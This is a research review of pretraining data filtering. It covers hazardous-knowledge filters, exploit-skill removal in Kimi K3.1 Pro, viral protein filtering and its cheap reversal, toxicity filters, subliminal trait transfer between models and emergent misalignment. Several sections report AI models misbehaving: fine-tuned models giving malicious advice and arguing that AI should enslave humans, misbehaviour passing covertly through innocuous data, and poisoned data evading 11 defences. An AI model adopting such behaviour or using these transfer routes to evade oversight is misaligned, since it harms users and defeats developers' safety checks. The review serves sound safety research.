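### Why did the more accurate classifier not help?

The strangest result was that, with the prompted classifier added, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The small rise may be noise, since a relative score near 1 has an error of about 0.06 on the same assumptions. Noise is a less likely explanation for the disappearance of the original benefit.

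A second step normally clears some of the documents that the first step flagged. If this one did, it must have cleared many of the documents that taught the tested facts, a problem that the F1 of 0.96 did not reveal.

Chen and colleagues suspect distribution shift. Each harmful document in their test set answered a hazardous question directly, but a textbook or research paper can mention the same fact in passing, among pages of ordinary science. A classifier that easily recognizes direct answers may often miss such mentions.

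They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt. A fine-tuned classifier can learn from examples what counts as harmful, including distinctions nobody has written down.

Another possible explanation is that the prompted classifier applied its policy correctly. WMDP's questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge and were chosen to be safe to publish, so a careful judge with a policy against dangerous content could reasonably clear a paper that teaches the answers. The filter would then fail on WMDP because the policy and the test covered different content. The team read samples of flagged text and found that they matched the content it wanted to remove, but it would also have needed to read cleared documents to tell these explanations apart.

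The F1 score and the final test of the trained model gave conflicting results on whether the prompted classifier was useful, even though the harmful labelled documents and the test questions both came from WMDP and covered the same subject. The F1 score would probably be an even less reliable guide for a developer whose labelled documents are less closely related to the final test.

### What made one second stage work?

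The two studies had similar designs but reached opposite results. O'Brien and colleagues found that the second stage cleared millions of documents with no measurable rise in hazardous knowledge, while Chen and colleagues found that it cancelled the filter's effect.

Several differences could explain this. O'Brien's classifier was trained on web pages from the corpus that the first stage had flagged, which are the kind of documents a second stage has to judge. Llama labelled those pages under instructions to count borderline cases as on target. The threshold of 0.0105 then cleared a document only when the classifier was almost certain it was off target. Chen's prompted classifier worked from a written policy, and nobody had tested it on real documents from the corpus. The studies also used different models, subjects and first stages, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

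The third difference, the threshold, may be the most important in practice. A second stage can do harm only by clearing documents it should have removed. A very low threshold limits that risk but also removes articles about oil prices and basketball.

A later experiment gives another reason not to treat a classifier's score as a measure of what a model learns from a document. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. They also fine-tuned both models on the same number of tokens from the target papers, which raised the test scores noticeably more, especially on the cloze test.

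The classifier may still have been right about the high-scoring documents. Many may have been on the target subject without covering the particular facts in WMDP-Bio, whereas the papers included the sources of the questions. The result does show that a model can learn very different amounts of the tested material from two documents with equally high scores. The researchers expect that an attacker with all the removed data, not just the highest-scoring part, would do better.

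The two studies also can't be compared by the size of their effects. The filters O'Brien's team used cut the models' margin above chance on their chosen questions by about two thirds, and Chen's cut it by one third. But the unfiltered models started with different amounts of knowledge, and Chen's team didn't report what share of its corpus the filter removed. A filter that deletes more text should have a larger effect, whichever method it uses.

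A fair ranking would require the filters to remove the same number of tokens from the same corpus, with the same rule for replacing them. It would also require several training runs per filter to measure how much the results vary by chance. With the spread of about one point seen here, two runs per filter would probably be too few. Cost may be why the 2025 experiments have only one model for each combination of filters, since the contract for O'Brien's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

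## Does removing the content remove the capability or the behaviour?

Even if a filter removes every target document, the model may work out the missing material from the documents that remain, and a user may supply it later in a prompt or through further training. How much of the filter's effect lasts depends partly on whether developers want to remove a capability, such as writing software exploits, or a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people.

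### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. The model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities as Moonshot scaled up post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this skill to security-related text in the general midtraining data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

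Moonshot then ran two versions of the model on an internal test built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code that the model chooses. The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

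The gap of 9.5 points looks small partly because both scores are near the top of the scale. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Allowing three attempts also narrows the gap. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt would solve this share within three:

1 − (1 − p)³

A score of 90.5% would then correspond to a p of about 54%, and 81.0% to about 43%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so these numbers are only an illustration. Either way, the filtered model could still do most of what the test required.

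This is partly because the test gives the model the source code and a hint, so it doesn't need to remember anything about the particular vulnerability. It needs to read unfamiliar code, guess what will break it, then test and correct the guess, as programmers do when they fix ordinary bugs. Moonshot kept the data that teaches those skills because customers want them.

Moonshot also removed the material late. Maier says K3.1 Pro uses the same base as the earlier Kimi K3 and differs mostly in post-training, so the base may already have learned much about security in pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, filtering late was much less effective than filtering from the start, so a developer who filtered security material from the start of pretraining might get a larger reduction than Moonshot did.

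All these figures come from Moonshot, and The Indian Express reported that nobody had independently verified them. Maier noted on October 26 that the announcement was a launch post with no details of the training data. The closest outside test is of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that model's results on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. A similar test of K3.1 Pro could check how capable the released model is, but measuring the effect of removing the content would also require the unfiltered version, which Moonshot would have to share.

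Moonshot's stated aim is to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, but doesn't claim that it is weak at hacking. Under that standard, a 9.5-point reduction can matter if it moves a model from just ahead of those closed models to just behind them. But K3.1 Pro is still better at exploits than Kimi K3 was, so the filter slowed improvement without reversing it.

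### Removing viruses from protein models

Moonshot's filter may have missed relevant documents, so its result may reflect the limits of that filter rather than of filtering in general. Protein models allow a cleaner test because a developer can choose what to remove without judging any writing. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and in doing so learns patterns that help predict a protein's shape or the effect of a mutation.

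Developers of open biological models already filter their data for safety. The training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured what such a filter does and how easily someone can undo it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the study. The researchers trained models of the standard ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They removed proteins according to the organism recorded in a public database. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and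 any non-viral proteins with closely similar sequences.

The filter did not depend on wording, and apart from errors in the database, it found what it was built to find. The researchers compared filtered and unfiltered models on three tasks: filling in hidden amino acids, predicting which mutations damage a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

The filter worked selectively. On the first task, the measure is the average penalty per hidden amino acid:

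loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(correct amino acidᵢ)

For models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised this loss on viral proteins by 0.161, which means the unfiltered model gave the correct amino acid about 17% higher probability on average (e^0.161 ≈ 1.17). On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. Filtering also made predictions of folding contacts in viral proteins less precise, by 2.8 percentage points in the largest model.

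Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. For non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

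A filter with the same accuracy for every virus still had very uneven effects. These are the changes in that correlation for the largest model:

| Viral family | Sets of measurements | Change after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae, which includes HIV | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae, which includes dengue | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae, which includes influenza | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae, which infect bacteria | 5 | −0.010 |
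| All viral sets | 31 | −0.124 |

The Flaviviridae figure is very uncertain because it rests on only three sets. The researchers are confident of a loss only for Retroviridae. The unfiltered models were also best at filling in retroviral proteins, and performance on that task generally fell most for the families those models handled best. Removing data can take away only what a model would have learned from it. A developer who checked only the average of −0.124 could easily believe that the filter had also protected against influenza proteins.

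When the researchers removed only some virus families, performance fell mostly on those families. The models evidently could not make up for the missing data with data from other viruses. A filter for all viruses and their lookalikes removed 42 times as many entries as a filter for human viruses alone, but did only 1.6 times as much damage to viral predictions in the 650-million-parameter models.

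### Putting the proteins back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. At every model size, average performance on the first two tasks returned to that of the unfiltered models. For the largest model, recovering the ability to fill in viral sequences took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). At $4 an hour for a suitable processor, that costs $47 to $79.

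Pretraining the same model takes about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning therefore undid the filter with less than 0.5% of the original computation, though it made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning to restore. The researchers had expected them to need fewer tokens because they learn more from each one. They did learn faster, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they still needed more. The amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the first task, relative to pretraining, grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank in their medical models. If the protein trend continued, the amount of fine-tuning required could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but results from five sizes of one design aren't enough to establish that.

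The researchers recovered part of the lost ability by fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone. Its correlation for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the filtered model still trailed it by 0.091. Some of what the filter suppressed was apparently a general skill that the model could partly learn from permitted data.

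The low price excludes the cost of finding and preparing the sequences, which is small for proteins because most of the relevant data is public. For hazardous biology texts, O'Brien and colleagues expected data to be a bigger obstacle than computation. Filtering probably gives more lasting protection when the removed material is hard to assemble again. When the removed material is a public database, filtering mainly adds a small expense for anyone who wants to restore the capability.

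The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they chose a design that is relatively poor at viral proteins. They also stopped training at less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2, while the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening, so longer training would probably make the filter look more effective. None of the three tasks measures how much the models would help someone cause harm.

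### What toxicity filters did to behaviour

Research on filtering for behaviour is older, and most of it concerns toxic text (abuse, threats and slurs). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models on web text after removing documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic. The models produced less toxic text, at least according to the same kind of classifier. But after strong filtering, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the output it still called toxic. Filtering also made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects.

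Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar harm in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tested methods such as further training on non-toxic text on already trained models, so their results don't directly measure the effect of pretraining filters. They traced the harm to the toxicity classifiers' training data, in which text that mentioned minorities was more likely to be labelled toxic. The audits of C4 showed the same bias in blocklists. A more accurate filter should reduce the harm in both cases.

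Even a perfect filter would have another drawback. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently selected data. Removing toxic text made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic documents instead made them better at recognising it. Filtering out abuse therefore makes a model less useful for moderating content or noticing that a user is being abusive.

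This trade-off has no close equivalent in the protein study. Developers who remove insults from the training data usually still want the model to recognise them, but those who remove viral proteins don't need it to.

### When the filtered model was easier to push

Maini and colleagues tested whether removing unsafe text makes a model's good behaviour last. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of their scored corpus, then trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Every model then complied with almost no harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned the models on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tried the harmful requests again. Even harmless training like this is known to weaken refusals.

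The table shows how often the models complied after the mathematics training. Each row from the third onwards adds a new kind of text to the row above it.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original data | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
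| Plus articles explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model's refusals less durable. The researchers think a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. The rewritten pages kept the subject but treated it differently. For instance, a language model turned an image-gallery page showing a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful.

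The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is weaker evidence than the fall to 20.0%, because a five-point difference between two training runs could partly be chance. Keeping only pages that score 0 is also a very strict filter, since even mild swearing raises a page's score, so the result can't show the effect of removing only the worst pages. The later rows show that adding text about how to behave can do more than deletion, but not how well the additions would have worked with the unsafe pages left in.

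The most effective version left unsafe pages in the training data. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages only, with the markers amounting to 5% of the passages' length. A model trained this way learns to expect the marker near unsafe text, so the software that generates answers can check how likely the marker is to come next and drop the continuations where it is most likely. The markers brought the success rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced them only after pretraining.

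### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on mixtures of relatively clean web text from C4 and toxic text from the forum 4chan. The models trained on more toxic text produced more of it, but they were also easier to correct. After being corrected to reduce toxicity, they had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than a model trained only on the clean text.

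The correction, inference-time intervention, changes the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers look for a direction in that activity that separates toxic from harmless text and push the model the other way. In simplified form:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's current state, v is the toxicity direction with length 1, and α sets the strength of the push. The method works well if v represents toxicity and little else. Suppose the model represents a useful feature, such as talk of illness, along another direction u, also of length 1. The push changes that feature by αc, where c is the cosine of the angle between u and v. With an α of 5, the feature moves by 3 if c is 0.6 but only by 0.5 if c is 0.1. A model trained on little toxic text is unlikely to learn a separate direction for toxicity, so v overlaps with u and correcting for toxicity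 also damages the useful feature. Li and colleagues found that toxicity became less entangled with other features as the share of toxic training data rose.

This doesn't mean developers should generally add 4chan to their data. The uncorrected models were more toxic, so the benefit depends on the developer applying the correction every time the model runs. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out, so the filtered version may still be the better choice for an open-weight model. The models were also small, and the experiments covered only one easily recognised behaviour.

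### Filtering text about AI misbehaviour

A newer proposal is to filter out writing about AI. Web text contains many stories and arguments in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to act. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with its keyword filter for writing about AI. The researchers gave the resulting models situations in which an AI has to choose between behaving well and behaving badly.

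Filtering reduced the share of bad choices, so it can change how a model tends to behave. Adding text had a larger effect. Mixing in synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well cut that share from 45% to 9%, while documents about AI systems that behave badly raised it. Ordinary post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them.

A model that picks the right answers to written questions in such a test could still act differently when it runs software on its own. The results agree with those of Maini and colleagues in one respect, which is that deleting bad examples leaves the model with fewer examples overall, while adding good ones gives it behaviour to learn from.

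### Does filtering work for knowledge and fail for propensities?

Filtering may work well for precise knowledge held in few documents and poorly for propensities, which would explain much of this. The argument is that such knowledge takes far more information to specify. A list of 1,000 unrelated facts, each with four equally likely possibilities, takes 2,000 bits. A model that wasn't trained on the list can't guess it, and a user would have to supply all of it. A tendency to be rude or polite takes very little information to specify. Ordinary novels and arguments contain enough hostility for a model to learn what rudeness is, and a user can ask for it in a sentence.

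The protein results fit the first half well. The sequences of a viral family are precise, data from other families could not replace them, and filtering them out removed the ability until someone put them back. The *Deep Ignorance* results on hazardous biology fit too, since filtered models scored near chance but could use the missing facts when a prompt contained them.

Filtering works when the remaining text contains too little to rebuild the knowledge, and this doesn't seem to require that the subject appear in few documents. Rathi and Radford removed medicine, which their classifier found on 18% of pages, and their filters were very effective. A subject with few documents is easier to remove completely, but a thorough filter can remove a large one if its vocabulary and facts are distinctive.

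Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because writing exploits is a capability and most of it survived filtering. As with a propensity, a model can assemble much of this skill from material that nobody would want to remove. Moonshot's late filtering may explain some of the survival, so the case is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to separate skills from facts when predicting what a filter will do.

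The second half of the hypothesis holds only for some goals. The studies from 2021 and 2023 found that filtering makes a model less toxic when nobody is trying to provoke it. Filtering works less well if the developer needs the model to recognise bad behaviour, or to keep refusing after further training. Propensities seem to be easier to reduce than to remove permanently.

Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models refused medical questions more reliably than the unfiltered one did, which is a counterexample to the claim that models need exposure in order to refuse. Perhaps they refused because the text was unfamiliar. A harmful request in everyday language may not give a filtered model that signal, because all the words are familiar. This explanation would reconcile the medical result with the one from Maini and colleagues, but nobody has tested it directly.

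The existing studies differ in their models, their filters and how they tried to recover what was removed, so they can't show how much of the contrast between knowledge and propensities is due to what was filtered. A direct test would filter the same corpus separately for a body of facts, a practical skill and a propensity, removing the same number of tokens each time. Researchers would then test for each one right after training, with help in the prompt, and after the same amount of fine-tuning.

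## Can data with no objectionable content still change a model?

Researchers have changed models by training them on data that most reviewers would approve. This conflicts with an assumption behind filtering by word list or classifier, that a model can learn from a document only what the document contains. The misses described so far fit that assumption, because the target content was still in the data, in other words, in scattered pieces or in a short passage.

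### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, trained one language model on the output of another. Researchers call the model that writes the data the teacher and the model that trains on it the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment in four steps:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions) to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
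2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators in the right format.
3. They fine-tuned the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction to love cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often answered that it preferred cats. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original study, students trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to misbehave broadly, and the misbehaviour passed to students through number lists even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

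Skills can pass to a student too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter student that became better at counting letters by training on its teacher's answers to general instructions. In one version of the experiment, its accuracy rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same kind of prompts stayed at 26.6%.

Some of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Suppose the teacher starts 3% of its lists with 387, while the same model without the prompt does so 1% of the time. No single list looks unusual, so a filter that checks one document at a time would miss the difference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists. The random numbers produced 40 to 92%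 of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four larger OLMo models, so the order of the numbers or their fit with the prompt must also matter in some models.

### Why would unrelated data have this effect?

Cloud and colleagues proved a result that explains part of it. In simplified form, suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For a given input, let g be the gradient, a list of how much the model's output changes as each weight changes. The two models' outputs then differ by about g · δ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

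Δ = η (g · δ) g

where η sets the size of the step. The dot product with δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · δ = η (g · δ)² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the step can't move the student in the opposite direction from the teacher, whatever the input was about. Suppose the model has two weights, δ is (3, 1), and g is (1, −1) for some unrelated input. Then g · δ is 2, and with η at 0.1 the student's weights change by (0.2, −0.2). The student's second weight decreases while the teacher's increased, but the dot product of the student's change with δ is 0.4, so overall the student moves in the teacher's direction. If δ came from training that strengthened a trait, the student's step tends to strengthen it as well.

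The proof requires a shared starting point, a small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof therefore doesn't guarantee the outcome of a whole training run. The proof also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been prompted, because that teacher's weights are identical to the student's.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the idea over many training steps on a small classifier of handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared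 with about 10% for guessing.

The student's training steps were only very slightly aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition (average cosine 0.0075), but the alignment was positive 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the aligned part of each step, digit accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. The student had evidently learned to recognize digits because the small aligned parts added up over many steps.

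*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. A prompt about loving cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training the student to write similar numbers shifts its activity in nearly the same direction, which also affects its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift while it wrote the data, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats.

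This would explain why some traits transfer and others don't. Across 16 animals, the student tended to pick up the preference when adding that animal's direction to an untrained model changed the model's answers. Preferences for four animals whose directions had no effect did not transfer at all. If this account is right, a student can acquire a trait only if the model already has a strong internal representation of it. Subliminal learning would then be a poor way to restore facts that a filter had removed, though none of these studies tested that.

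### Does the teacher have to be the same model?

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Later studies found exceptions, but most were much weaker. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned many pairs of small models and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students with a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students. Because the median excludes the other students, it overstates the typical effect.

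| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

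A larger experiment had similar results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on two students trained on the same million number lists, which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote when prompted to love cats. A student from the same Qwen model named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A student from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a student from the Nemotron family, which scored 9.8% before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% after.

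Even between copies of the same model, the effect can weaken or disappear when the training method or system prompt changes. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended heavily on the number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all the original weights instead. One of their Qwen students named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

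Tang and colleagues got transfer by training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so transfer doesn't require LoRA. But a developer who changes the training method or prompt might weaken the effect considerably without knowing it was there.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Number lists are rare in ordinary training data, and some earlier experiments on ordinary language may have left hints of the trait in the text. Gisler and colleagues designed a stricter test. They started with 1,000 sentences that didn't mention animals, on subjects such as microscopes. They gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt to love a particular animal and had it rewrite the sentences under strict instructions to preserve their meaning. The students were copies of the same model.

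GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed refusals, comments about the task, and paraphrases with words related to the animal. For dolphins, the blocklist included "ocean", "swim" and "sonar". A second model, GPT-5-mini, rescored samples for the two animals with the strongest results and rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted.

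Each student trained for ten epochs on 10,000 paraphrases, then answered each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times. Control students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

| Animal | Before training | Neutral teacher | Teacher prompted to love the animal | Difference between teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 points |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 points |
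| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 points |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 points |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 points |

The owl result was not statistically significant, although the 48-point effect through numbers had also involved owls. Earlier attempts with dogs and flies, using different instructions, also failed.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that attacked their favourite animal, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. Students' preference for the animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles, about as much as when the sentences were unrelated to the animal. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks produced no significant change, so frequent mentions of dolphins alone don't explain the result.

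The teachers softened a few of the attacks, changing "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters", for example. The researchers found seven softened or reversed sentences among the dolphin paraphrases they checked, or 0.3% of those the first judge had accepted. That seems too few to account for a rise of 18 points. No person systematically checked the whole set for fidelity, so subtler differences in tone could remain.

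The control also leaves it unclear how much of each increase came from the particular preference. The neutral teacher had no prompt about loving anything, and the effect was largest for the animals that the model already named most often. A teacher prompted to love a different animal would show this more clearly.

A classifier that judged every sentence correctly would approve all of these paraphrases. The original sentence about microscopes, for example, contains nothing about dolphins, and neither does its paraphrase. With the reworded test questions discussed earlier, the model learned what the text said, so a good enough semantic classifier could recognise the content in its new wording. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

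### Training signals that aren't in the text

In some training methods, such as on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the words. A filter can check the text, but the teacher influences the student through the probabilities.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that a teacher's bad behaviour passed to the student this way, even on harmless prompts. The effect was stronger than when the student trained on text the teacher had written. Changing the data while keeping the same teacher affected how much bad behaviour the student acquired, but the teacher determined which kinds of request brought it out most strongly.

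Tang and colleagues found that this method also passed a preference for bears between different models, in 26 of the 30 pairs they tried. Part of this effect is easier to explain than the one in the number experiments, because the teacher gave animal words higher probabilities even where the text mentioned no animals. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the training signal in one version of the method, the effect fell sharply. A developer could therefore reduce the effect by filtering the probabilities as well as the text, though some of it remained when the teacher and student were the same model.

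### Narrow data with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found that training on one narrow kind of bad answer can make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans.

Unlike the animal paraphrases, this data is flawed, but a filter may not be designed to detect that kind of flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces a sample in which the code copies a file and then lets every user on the computer change it. Neither the request nor the answer mentions a security problem. A control dataset contains similarly flawed code, but the user openly asks for the flawed code to test a security scanner. Training on that dataset did not make models misbehave, yet its prompts use the word "vulnerabilities",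 so a keyword filter for hacking could remove the harmless dataset and keep the harmful one.

Other researchers have produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the effect in eight subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones, so a filter that removes only obvious errors could leave the more damaging data in place.

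Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open-weight models on 5,400 examples of subtly bad advice on medicine, law and security. The dataset's creators had already removed openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged as dangerous. The trained models still gave coherent but misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test prompts, compared with at most 0.4% for models trained on good advice in the same subjects. The test has only eight questions, and a language model grades the answers against fixed cut-offs, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast.

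The table compares the main kinds of data. Only the entry for subtly bad advice under "harm classifier" is based on running a filter. The others are predictions from descriptions or samples of the data.

| Training data | Broad misbehaviour? | Topic filter | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code with no explanation | Yes | Probably passes it as ordinary programming | Passes it unless trained to find security flaws |
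| Flawed code that the user openly requests | No | Probably flags it if hacking is a target | May flag it |
| Obviously wrong health advice | Yes | Flags it only if all health advice is a target | Probably flags much of it |
| Subtly bad medical or legal advice | Yes | Flags it only if the whole subject is a target | Passed the examples used |
| Odd but harmless tastes | Yes, in one experiment | Passes it | Passes it |

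The last row is the closest to data with no objectionable content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives an example in which the model's text expresses "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". A classifier that checked medical facts or tested code for security flaws could catch much of the data in the other rows, although it would cost more to build and run than a filter that recognises a subject.

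Removing only the most sensitive subject would probably not prevent the effect. Askin and colleagues trained models on bad answers in medicine, finance and sport, across four tasks that included giving advice and summarising. Misbehaviour spread readily between subjects but less readily between tasks. So bad financial advice that a medical filter ignores could still make a model's medical advice worse. They also found that the damage is often easy to reverse, since training on good answers from almost any subject and task brought the misbehaviour close to zero.

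A likely explanation is that the model learned during pretraining what a malicious character sounds like, and the narrow data makes it adopt that character. Vetter and colleagues found internal features that respond to requests for an "evil" assistant. When they strengthened one of these features in a model trained only on good advice, 62% of its answers were misaligned. Weakening such features in some of the misaligned models lowered the rate to about 1%.

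Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that poisoned fine-tuning data still affected models despite 11 defences that work on the data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, found thousands of ordinary-looking fine-tuning datasets with side effects. Machine-learning researchers could predict these effects in only 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Because reading data is a poor guide to its effects, a developer may need to choose some data by its predicted or measured effect instead.

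### Does ordinary web text do this?

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from fine-tuning on text that language models wrote. Vetter and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody has caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. They tried to do so by selecting, from a million web documents, those that most strongly activated the features linked to misbehaviour. Many of these were opinion posts or fan pages about fictional characters. They then converted up to 1,000 of the selected documents into answers to invented prompts, keeping the original content and tone.

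Models trained on these documents gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and in that case another 32% of their answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. The researchers couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing caused the difference. They fine-tuned finished chat models, so the result doesn't show what the same documents would do in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* changed models' behavior by adding documents to their pretraining data, but those documents openly described how AI systems behave, so a topic filter could find them.

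Subliminal learning in the strict sense needs a teacher model, so it can't come from text written by people. Much web text now comes from language models, but from many different ones, and a model pretrained from scratch doesn't share their starting weights. Transfer should therefore be weak, judging by the experiments across models. Tang and colleagues also found that the smallest Pythia models passed on little through numbers until late in pretraining, when the effect rose sharply.

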